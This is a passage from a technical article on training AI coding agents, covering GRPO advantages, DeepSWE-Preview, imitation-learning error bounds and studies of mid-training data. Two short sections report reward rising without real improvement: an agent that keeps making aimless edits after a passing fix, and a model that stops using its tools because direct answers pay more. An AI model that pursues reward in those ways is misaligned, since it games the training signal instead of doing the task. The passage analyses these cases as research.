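$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_t m_{i,t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

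Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for the rest, and $N$ is the number of tokens it wrote. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, $\varepsilon$, in the intended direction, which limits how much one batch can change the model. Many versions also penalize drift from a reference model.

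Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 when four of 16 attempts succeed, and 3.87 when only one does. Together AI left out this division when training DeepSWE-Preview because it biases the updates according to a task's difficulty.

A model trained with GRPO can learn from failures. GRPO makes the tokens in failed attempts less likely, as long as another attempt at the same task succeeded, whereas imitation can at most mask a bad step so that it doesn't count towards the loss.

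But every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If the six-step bug fix is one of the passing attempts, the careless edit at step 3 gets the same +0.75 as the correct edit at step 5. If a failed attempt found the right file straight away, the step that found it still gets a negative advantage. GRPO relies on these errors averaging out over many groups. Careless edits should turn up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so the model should gradually make fewer of them. The averaging takes longer when attempts have many steps and successes are rare.

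### Tasks the model almost never solves

If all 16 attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This is the main objection to relying on RL alone. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups ($1 - 0.99^{16}$) contain at least one success. At a 10% success rate, about 81% do.

A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as useless, so very easy tasks waste effort too. The table gives the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, assuming that attempts are independent:

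| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

At a 1% success rate, developers would need about 108 attempts on average to get one useful group of 16. That group would usually contain a single success, and training would push the model to repeat that whole attempt, including any lucky guesses.

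Average scores can hide the problem. If a model solves 10% of a training set, it might be solving every task one time in ten, and most groups would be useful. But if it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, none would be.

Larger groups help only to a limited extent. Using 64 attempts instead of 16 raises the chance of any success on the 1% task from 15% to 47%, but the success rate per attempt stays the same. Rewards for partial progress let the algorithm distinguish between failures, though someone then has to decide what counts as progress. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty is probably the simplest remedy. The DeepSWE-Preview team also tried RL on two other collections of software tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym. Together AI reports that neither led to much improvement, and often every attempt failed on a large share of the tasks. The collection that worked,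 R2E-Gym, had enough tasks of graded difficulty for the model to move on to harder ones as it improved.

The calculation also weakens the claim that RL can exceed any teacher, because the tasks that would require a model to surpass its teachers are the ones it is least likely to solve by chance. RL has to work up to those tasks through easier ones, or start from a model that already succeeds sometimes, which imitation can provide. If imitation raised the success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, more than five times as many groups would be useful.

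### DeepSWE-Preview and what overtook it

DeepSWE-Preview was the best-known demonstration in 2025 that a coding agent could learn from RL without agentic mid-training or SFT on recorded bug fixes. Its starting model, Qwen3-32B, solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 42.2% after 200 rounds. Each round had 512 attempts, so the model made about 100,000 attempts in total and saw each of the 4,500 tasks nearly three times, with a group of attempts each time. The starting score matters because a model that already solves almost a quarter of such problems will produce plenty of groups with both successes and failures.

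Together AI compared the result with the scores of same-size models trained to imitate stronger commercial models. SWE-agent-LM scored 40.2%, Skywork-SWE 38.0% and R2EGym-Agent 34.4%. Of these, R2EGym-Agent used the same harness as DeepSWE-Preview, but it started from an older Qwen model, so RL may not explain the whole 7.8-point gap.

The team's own attempt at imitation is a more useful comparison. It trained Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, and the resulting models scored slightly below SWE-agent-LM, so just under 40%. RL therefore beat imitation by only a few points when both started from the same model. Applying RL to the imitation-trained models did not improve them after 100 rounds.

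The team also found that learning from some successful attempts was harmful. An agent might fix the bug within ten steps without detecting that it had done so, then edit unrelated files until it ran out of steps. The tests still passed, so plain GRPO would have reinforced the aimless edits too. The team therefore excluded every attempt that hit a limit on time, length or steps, so that the model earned a reward only when it deliberately submitted its work. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

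When DeepSWE-Preview was released, another open model, the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small, already had a higher single-attempt score of 46.6%, though in a different harness. Models of similar size trained largely by imitation have since scored much higher. ROME reached 57.4% with some RL, and NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% with none, though differences between harnesses may explain part of the gap.

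Those results show that a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 could still learn much more from imitation. They are weaker evidence against RL in general, because the recordings came from stronger models. Developers commonly use RL in the final stage of training their strongest models, and the first good teacher has to be trained without a stronger model to imitate.

Laboratories that publish their methods in 2026 mostly treat RL as one part of a longer recipe. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its 35-billion-parameter Agents-A1. The team began with SFT on trajectories averaging 45,000 tokens. It then trained specialist models, using RL for search, tool calling and following instructions, and further SFT for science. Finally, a single student model made its own attempts while the specialists corrected its choices token by token. The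 Kuaishou team combined its specialists in a similar way. Its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* argues that the main obstacle to better coding agents is the training infrastructure around the model, starting with environments that run reliably, rather than the model's size. In both recipes, the final model learns from situations its own actions created.

### When the reward rises and the model stops using its tools

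A model's reward can rise without the model becoming a better agent. The clearest evidence comes from *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026), a study by researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems using Python code and rewarded only a correct final answer.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ReTool, an existing RL method for tool use, and with the researchers' own method, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA). Each model made 25,600 attempts over the first 100 training steps:

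| Measure | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during training | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| Attempts that used a tool | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Tool calls made | 730 | 54,924 |
| Average on six mathematics tests | 28.6% | 33.2% |

Accuracy rose during training under both methods, and ReTool's reward was slightly higher. But the ReTool model had almost stopped running code, and its average on the six tests was barely higher than the 28.3% of a model trained with GRPO and no tools.

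The model dropped the tools because answering directly earned more reward at first, and RL reinforced it. Before any training, the model averaged 21.0% when it answered directly and 5.5% when prompted to use code. Once nearly every attempt avoids the tools, few groups contain a successful attempt that uses them, so the algorithm has little tool use to reinforce. This resembles the problem of tasks that the model never solves, except that here a whole behaviour has disappeared.

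In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept using its tools over 500 steps of multi-turn GRPO but became worse at using them. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a reference that used no tools. The share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly, from 68% before the peak to 72% after it, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%.

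The researchers traced the decline to the way GRPO spreads credit over an attempt. For a group with both outcomes, they proved that the total credit on tool-call tokens is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ the number of tokens the model wrote, and $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. In this version of GRPO, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across turns. If incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, the total is negative and the update discourages tool calls overall, even when most attempts are correct.

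For example, a group might contain one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempt makes one 60-token call and then answers, averaging 30 tool tokens per turn over two turns. In the incorrect attempt, the first call crashes, and the model tries twice more before answering wrongly, averaging 45 tool tokens per turn over four turns. The correct attempt has an advantage of +1.41 and the incorrect one −0.71. Weighted by tool tokens, the correct attempt contributes about +85 to the tool calls and the incorrect one about −127.

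Retries make this pattern common. The 3-billion-parameter model made another call on the next turn after 89% of failed first calls but only 12% of successful ones. Failed attempts therefore accumulate calls, and all of them lose credit, including retries that ran correctly. Averaging over tokens strengthens this effect because long attempts count for more. Tool credit was negative in 81% of training batches with the usual weighting by token, compared with 8% when every attempt was weighted equally.

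TACA makes three changes to GRPO:

- If the average advantage on the tool-call tokens for a task is negative, the algorithm adds a constant that brings it up to zero.
- It compares the rewards of attempts that used tools with those that answered directly, and adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or an answer in favour of whichever did better.
- It stores tool calls from the model's own correct attempts and trains the model to imitate them.

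Compared with multi-turn GRPO, TACA raised the average on the six tests from 28.6% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3-billion model and from 42.6% to 46.0% for a 7-billion model. The 1.5-billion model also improved from 56.8% to 67.2% on WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

The researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs, or test models above 7 billion parameters or long software tasks. A coding agent also can't stop using its tools as the small mathematics model did, since it has no other way to open a file. The gradual loss of working tool calls seems more relevant to coding agents, because they too make mistakes and retry.

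Removing any one of TACA's three changes lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 to 3.0 points, and removing the stored tool calls lowered it the most. That part of the method is ordinary imitation with loss masking, on recordings of the model's own successes.

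## Why recorded trajectories differ from live interaction

The tool calls that TACA stores and imitates come from the model in training. Most recorded trajectories come from a different model or from developers' reconstructions of human work, so the model trains on histories that another agent produced. They also differ from live attempts because whoever wrote the record may already have known the answer, and developers often keep only the successes. The tool responses are fixed too, so a recording contains responses only to the actions the teacher took.

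### Histories that another agent produced

A student might delete a bracket at step 3 of the leap-year bug fix, which would stop dates.py from loading. The recording contains no history like that, so the student has to choose its next action without relevant training.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of this distribution mismatch. Suppose a student picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on histories the expert produced. Over a task of $T$ steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step, the student's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $\varepsilon T^2$.

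Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation. In the worst case, a student that makes one error is lost for the rest of the task. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then wastes the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

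A longer task gives the student more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose when it does, which is why $T$ appears twice. With an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives these results:

| Steps in the task | Runs free of error | Expected loss if an error costs one step | Expected loss if the student never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 steps | 0.5 steps |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 steps | 2.0 steps |
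| 50 | 61% | 0.5 steps | 10.9 steps |
| 100 | 37% | 1 step | 37.2 steps |
| 200 | 13% | 2 steps | 114.3 steps |

Increasing the task length from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss in the last column. The growth slows for very long tasks because a student can't lose more steps than the task has.

This is a worst case, and it is pessimistic for software because the theorem counts any departure from the expert as an error. An agent that searches for "February" instead of "parse_date" probably hasn't hurt its chances of completing the task.

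### Records written with hindsight

A merged code change records the developer's final edits but omits most of the steps that led to them. *daVinci-Dev* rebuilt trajectories from such changes. It identified the relevant files by listing those that the finished change modified, which it calls reverse engineering, and put their contents near the start of the training text.

For the leap-year bug, a record made this way would contain the user's complaint, then dates.py, then the correct edit. It would omit the search, its two matches, and any file the developer read but didn't change. If the developer saved only the final version, the record would also omit the careless edit and the failed test.

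The explanations in these records also depend on hindsight. A Qwen3 model read each complete change and wrote a summary, which the team placed before the edits. The same model expanded terse commit messages into descriptions of what each commit achieved, and these also come before the code. The text therefore looks like reasoning that led to an edit, but the model wrote it after seeing the edit.

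A model can learn a lot about writing fixes from this data, but it gets no practice in finding the right file, because the right file is always included. *daVinci-Dev* acknowledges that the reconstructed records lack the cycle of editing, testing and revising, and adds real rollouts for that reason.

Real rollouts have less of this problem because the teacher also had to search. But a large teacher may open the correct file immediately because it learned about a popular library in pre-training. A smaller student that copies this behavior without the same knowledge will be guessing.

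### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

Hindsight can also mislead a model about what its own actions mean. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. If the records of the expert's actions leave out what the expert knew, a model trained on them gets data in which every opened box contains the prize.

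This prediction is correct for the expert. But when the model has to act, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always contained the prize in its training data, even though the correct probability is one half.

In the bug-fix example, a student trained on reconstructed changes has been trained only on examples where the agent opens the file that contains the bug. If the student guesses and opens calendar.py, that choice looks like evidence that the bug is there, and the student may start editing.

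Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact about the task, $a$ the action and $o$ the response. The expert's action carries information about $\theta$, but the model's own action doesn't, so the two cases need different updates:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model chose the action itself. Self-delusion consists of using the left-hand formula where the right-hand one applies.

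Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In one of their three sample runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When they applied the right-hand formula instead, the imitator ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three runs.

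This problem is separate from distribution mismatch. A larger model or more recordings would reduce the student's errors on the expert's histories, but according to Ortega and colleagues, the bias from hidden knowledge remains no matter how good the model or how large the dataset. Marking which tokens came from the agent doesn't help either, since the agent that wrote them in the recordings had the hidden knowledge.

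Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have a negligible effect when observations are informative enough about the task. For example, opening calendar.py shows the agent what the file contains, and the absence of date-checking code should quickly outweigh the false evidence. Self-delusion is probably a greater danger when the user's request is vague and the tools return little to clarify it.

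### Keeping only the successes

A successful trajectory can still contain mistakes. The six-step bug fix includes a careless edit, but it would pass the usual filter because the tests pass at the end. The filter would remove runs in which the agent made the same edit and never worked out the leap-year rule.

Figures from Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, make it possible to estimate how much recovery such a filter removes. They ran several models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and counted runs with an execution error, meaning a malformed call, an exception or an action that the environment rejected. The last column below follows from the other three:

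| Model | Runs with an error | Success rate with an error | Success rate without one | Successful runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 8.2% | 40.1% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.3% | 20.6% | 41.5% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 42.9% | 60.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 33.3% | 80.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.1% | 27.8% | 78.1% | 54.5% |

With GPT-5.1 as the teacher, about one successful recording in 25 would show a recovery from an execution error, compared with more than half with Claude Sonnet 4. So recovery is often rare in filtered data, but how often it appears depends heavily on the teacher. A teacher that seldom makes execution errors gives the student very few recoveries to learn from. These counts also leave out errors of judgement, such as the careless leap-year edit, which ran without an error message.

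Developers can reduce the selection effect by keeping failed runs, as *daVinci-Dev* did in mid-training, but a failed run often contains an error and no successful repair. Even a good recovery starts from the kind of mistake the teacher makes, and a weaker student is likely to make different ones.

### Tool responses that cannot change

At step 1 of the recording, the teacher searches for "parse_date" and gets two matches. If the student would rather run the tests first, that might be better, since it would show which dates the program gets wrong. The recording doesn't include the result of running the tests at that point, so it can't be used to compare the two choices. The imitation loss still raises the probability of the teacher's search, which makes running the tests less likely.

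Combining recordings doesn't fix this in general. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a student departs from its recording, training can't continue with another recording that begins with the student's action, because the second recording may come from a different task. For example, a trajectory that opens with a full test run might concern a crash in the payment code, and its test results would be irrelevant to the leap-year bug. They show that the problem would persist even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and responses but not the hidden facts behind each one.

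A recording also captures the environment at only one moment. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that fails when a website changes a button from "Add to Cart" to "Add to Basket".

If a working container still exists, developers can run the student's action in it and get the real response, but they are then using live interaction. For most reconstructed code changes, nobody has built a container.

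### When imitation avoids the quadratic cost

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is the most important reply to the compounding-error argument. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. The 2024 paper examines how low the error gets for a given number of recordings when the student trains with log loss, the loss that mid-training and SFT use.

They found that the quadratic cost disappears under certain conditions. The student must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. It must share what it learns across steps, as a language model does by using the same parameters throughout. And the total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, which is true of a reward of 0 or 1 for passing the tests. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's expected reward then falls short of the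 expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recordings. The length of the task, $T$, does not appear.

The proof counts whole attempts instead of steps. The student and the expert have identical histories until the student first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that the student departs at some point is therefore the same on its own histories as on the expert's, so the mismatch between the two does not affect the result. A departure can lower the total reward by at most $R$, however early it happens. Log loss summed over a whole recording directly controls the chance of any departure.

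This is consistent with the table of compounding errors. A student with a 1% error rate per step will still depart from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs. But a recording of a 200-step task contains twice as many decisions to learn from. If the longer task is no more complicated, the same number of recordings should bring the error rate down to about 0.5%, and the student would then depart from the expert in $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or again 63%, of 200-step runs.

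Rajaraman and colleagues proved that quadratic growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the student can consult the expert during its own attempts. Their worst case assumes the student must learn each step separately. Foster and colleagues show that when the student shares parameters across steps, consulting the expert still doesn't improve the general guarantee. This matters for DAgger, the standard remedy for compounding errors, which has an expert label the situations the student reaches.

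Language-model agents only partly meet these conditions. Teachers usually choose tokens with some randomness, and the guarantee improves more slowly for a random expert, so halving the gap can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. A small student may be unable to match a much larger teacher exactly. The analysis also assumes that the expert acts only on information the student has, so it doesn't cover records written with hindsight.

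Foster and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the gap between student and expert can grow with the length of the task when longer tasks require a more complex policy. They gave each student the same network design as its expert, to make sure it could represent the expert's behaviour. The gap did not grow with length in an Atari game or a simulation of a walking figure. It did grow when the student had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. Long software tasks are probably more like the brackets, as an agent has to keep track of everything it has opened, changed and broken.

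Foster and colleagues also describe a benefit of live practice unrelated to length. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A student limited to recordings has to master the first action, while one that practises can learn the correction instead. They call the example contrived, but the bug fix resembles it. There are many ways to write the first edit, and learning to respond to a test that fails on 29 February 2023 may be easier than learning to reproduce the expert's edit.

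### Mistakes that can be undone

Mistakes in software are often easier to recover from than the worst case assumes. An agent can restore a file, and a failed test usually changes nothing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a much better bound for such cases. If the expert could recover from any single error with an added loss of at most $u$, the total added loss over $T$ steps at error rate $\varepsilon$ is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Fixing the careless leap-year edit takes two extra steps, one more edit and one more test run. With $u = 2$ and a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the expected loss is at most 2 steps, compared with 37 for a student that never recovers.

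But this bound measures $\varepsilon$ on the student's own histories, including the ones that follow its mistakes. A student that is accurate on the teacher's histories may be much less accurate after breaking dates.py. The bound also depends on the expert's ability to recover from an error, and the student may not know how to undo an error that the expert could.

Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. After recovering once, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Easier tasks may explain some of the difference between successful and unsuccessful runs, but these rates are incompatible with the assumption that one error ruins the rest of a run.

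### Models that err more after their own errors

The calculations so far assume that the error rate stays constant during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this assumption with a deliberately simple task. Each model was given a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

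To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

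Errors in the history also made larger models perform worse. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100, so text length was no longer a problem for them.

Qwen3's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' RL training might explain this, since RL rewards success instead of likely continuations. But they also point out that the software deletes a thinking model's earlier reasoning between turns, which may let it treat each turn afresh. Their experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

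Adding numbers is also very different from fixing software. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from more realistic tests and judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of those from ALFWorld, 33% from the shopping simulation WebShop and 20% from GAIA. They caution that judging which steps in these tasks are correct is subjective.

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in ALFWorld. They paused runs partway through, inserted failed actions and error messages into the history, and let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. As a control, they inserted neutral turns of equal length:

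| Turns inserted | Change in success, failed turns | Change in success, neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failures themselves had a modest effect, lowering the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the drop caused by the extra text. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time with no errors in its history and 6.7% of the time when errors made up at least 40% of it. Most of that gap must have other causes, such as harder tasks producing more errors.

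One cause of self-conditioning may be copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call had failed. When the models were given four candidate actions, their average probability of repeating the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. The call's text in the history accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed most of the problem. Deleting the failed attempt made repetition worse, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake. The copying effect was weaker in the larger of these models, so it may matter much less for capable agents.

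Cleaning up the history has another drawback when an agent's actions change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers established self-conditioning by inserting false histories in tasks with no environment. In the bug-fix example, deleting the careless edit from the history would leave the edit itself in dates.py, and the agent would keep working with a mistaken belief about what the file contains.

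In Wang and colleagues' study, models encountered their own errors during RL but did not learn to avoid them. The study trained six combinations of model and environment with a reward for success alone. In all six, failed calls and error messages took up a larger share of the history after training than before. Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.2%. Wang and colleagues then tried adding a second reward for calls that ran properly. When they simply summed the two rewards, the share of errors still ended above its starting level in four of the six combinations. It fell below that level in all six only when they computed a separate advantage for each reward and then combined the advantages. With that method, Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld reached 41.2%.

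## Which recorded data works: full trajectories, single skills or records of human work

Developers who train on recordings have to choose what to record. Some break an agent's work into single skills, such as finding the faulty file or writing the edit, and train each one separately. Others rebuild the whole workflow from records of human work, usually pull requests. A third group runs an agent in a real environment and keeps the full trajectory.

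Most published corpora mix these kinds of data, so the most useful experiments add or remove one kind and keep the later training the same. In software engineering, these experiments suggest that real trajectories help more per token than any other data. But developers still use far more of the other data, and in one experiment on tool use, adding a single kind of trajectory made the agent worse.

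### Teaching the skills separately

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained around a workflow called Agentless, in which a fixed program, rather than the model, decides what happens next. The program gives the model the user's complaint and a list of the repository's files, and prompts it to name the files that need changing. In a new request, it supplies those files and prompts the model for the edit. Another request is for a test that reproduces the bug. With the leap-year bug, the model would name dates.py in one response and write the corrected code in another, without ever searching the repository or reading a failing test.

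Single responses are easier to train than long attempts, because a program can check each one and no reward has to cover dozens of steps. Yang and colleagues treat Agentless as an intermediate step, and they expect a model with strong separate skills to need only a few trajectories to become a good agent.

Their mid-training data came mostly from GitHub:

| Data | Unique tokens | Tokens used in training |
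|---|---|---|
| Pull requests rewritten as single requests for files or edits | 50B | 50B |
| Pull requests as sequences of commits | 20B | 20B |
| Model-written reasoning about which files to change | 10B | 40B |
| Simulated agent interactions | 10B | 40B |

The Kimi-Dev team repeated the synthetic data four times, so simulated interactions made up more than a quarter of the 150 billion tokens. Kimi-Dev therefore doesn't test single skills alone.

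The simulations needed no working environment because the Qwen2.5 model could search and open files but couldn't run anything. The team then made the simulated agent open some files it had wrongly chosen, inserted a remark that these needed no change, and finished with the developer's real commits rewritten as edits. In the leap-year example, the agent might open calendar.py, dismiss it, and then edit dates.py. Some of the resulting records therefore include opened files that don't contain the bug, which the records in *daVinci-Dev* lack. However, no tests run, so the records never show a fix failing.

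After mid-training, the team trained the model with SFT and then RL, both in the Agentless format. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests for each issue, and 48.0% when it wrote one of each. To turn it into an agent, the team trained it on 5,016 public trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then solved 48.6% in a single attempt.

The strongest evidence for training on separate skills is how few trajectories the model needed. With 100 trajectories, it matched the best single-attempt score that the original Qwen2.5 model reached with all 5,016. A version with only the mid-training did worse than the finished model with almost no trajectories, but matched it with about 200.

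To find where the extra successes came from, Yang and colleagues used another model to identify the point in each run at which the agent had finished its first fix but not yet tested it. Over three runs of the 500 issues, the agent built on the original model had 484 correct fixes at that point and 578 at the end, compared with 605 and 718 for the agent built on the finished model. So 121 of the 140 extra successes were correct before testing. Agentless training mainly improved the first fixes and did much less for testing and revision, as one might expect, since the model never reads a test result in that workflow.

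### Keeping the workflow together

*daVinci-Dev* argues that a model trained this way still has to learn how to combine its skills. It therefore keeps the reported issue, the relevant files and the edits together in one training document. Of its 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, 41.9 billion come from about 740,000 Python repositories. The other 26.7 billion come from the 10,000 most-starred repositories in any language and include the developers' comments and reviews.

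The team tested the data with two SFT sets. The weak set was the same 5,016 trajectories, or 0.11 billion tokens. The strong set was its own 18,500 passing rollouts, or 0.7 billion tokens. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, for the 72-billion-parameter model:

| Training before the final SFT | Weak SFT | Strong SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-Dev's mid-training | about 46.0 | not tested |
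| Kimi-Dev's mid-training, SFT and RL | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| Pull requests as whole workflows | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Whole workflows plus real rollouts | not tested | 58.5 |

With weak SFT, mid-training on whole workflows matched Kimi-Dev's mid-training while using fewer than half the tokens. The *daVinci-Dev* team estimated the Kimi-Dev figure from a graph. The two recipes also differed in their filters, learning rates and how often they repeated data, so the lower token count may not come from keeping workflows whole. Neither team ran a direct test, which would compare training on the same pull requests split into separate tasks and kept whole, using equal numbers of tokens.

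The quality of the SFT data mattered much more than either choice. Without mid-training, replacing the weak SFT set with the strong one raised the score by 18.6 points. Mid-training on pull requests added 8.4 points when followed by weak SFT, but only 1.9 when followed by strong SFT, even with rollouts included. After strong SFT, Kimi-Dev lost its advantage and scored slightly below the model with no mid-training.

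The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Training on pull requests raised its score from 34.8% to 39.5% with weak SFT and from 53.0% to 54.1% with strong SFT. Adding rollouts raised the strong SFT score to 56.1%.

The most likely explanation is that a model already learns from 18,500 good trajectories most of what it would learn from the pull requests. A developer with few trajectories can gain a lot from records of human work, but one with many can expect to gain only a point or two. *daVinci-Dev* applied no RL to its models, so it is unclear whether that small gain would remain after a full post-training pipeline.

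### What real rollouts add

The team also tried several combinations of data, with and without the strong SFT set. Each cell gives the score of the 32-billion model and then the 72-billion one:

| Mid-training data | Tokens | No SFT | Strong SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | not tested | 53.0 / 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | 41.9B | not tested | 52.9 / 56.5 |
| Rollouts | 4.5B | 43.7 / 47.1 | not tested |
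| Python pull requests and rollouts | 46.4B | 49.9 / 54.8 | 53.6 / 57.8 |
| All pull requests and rollouts | 73.1B | not tested | 56.1 / 58.5 |

Python pull requests alone added nothing to strong SFT at either size, although the team had chosen them to resemble the benchmark. Adding rollouts raised the scores by 0.7 and 1.3 points, and then adding the general pull requests raised them by another 2.5 and 0.7. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The team averaged each score over four evaluation runs, but that doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

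The differences without SFT are larger. Three quarters of the rollouts had failed their tests, and the team used the passing ones three times each, which raised the total from 3.1 billion tokens to 4.5 billion. Adding Python pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 7.7 points, and the team concludes that training on rollouts requires the broader knowledge in pull requests. That may be right, but the gain could also come from the mixture having ten times as many tokens.

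In the same two tables, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 56.6% after five passes of ordinary SFT on the 0.7 billion tokens of passing rollouts. It scored 54.8% after mid-training on the 46.4-billion-token mixture without SFT, although the mixture contained those same rollouts. The failed rollouts in the mixture may not explain the lower score, because SFT also masked the tool responses and used a different learning rate. Still, mid-training on a large corpus didn't replace a short SFT stage on selected successes.

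Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a cleaner test of what trajectories add. They mid-trained their 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens twice, once with the full blend and once without the trajectories, which made up about 10% of it. They then applied identical SFT:

| Mid-training | SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33B tokens | 57.1% | 48.6% | 22.1% |
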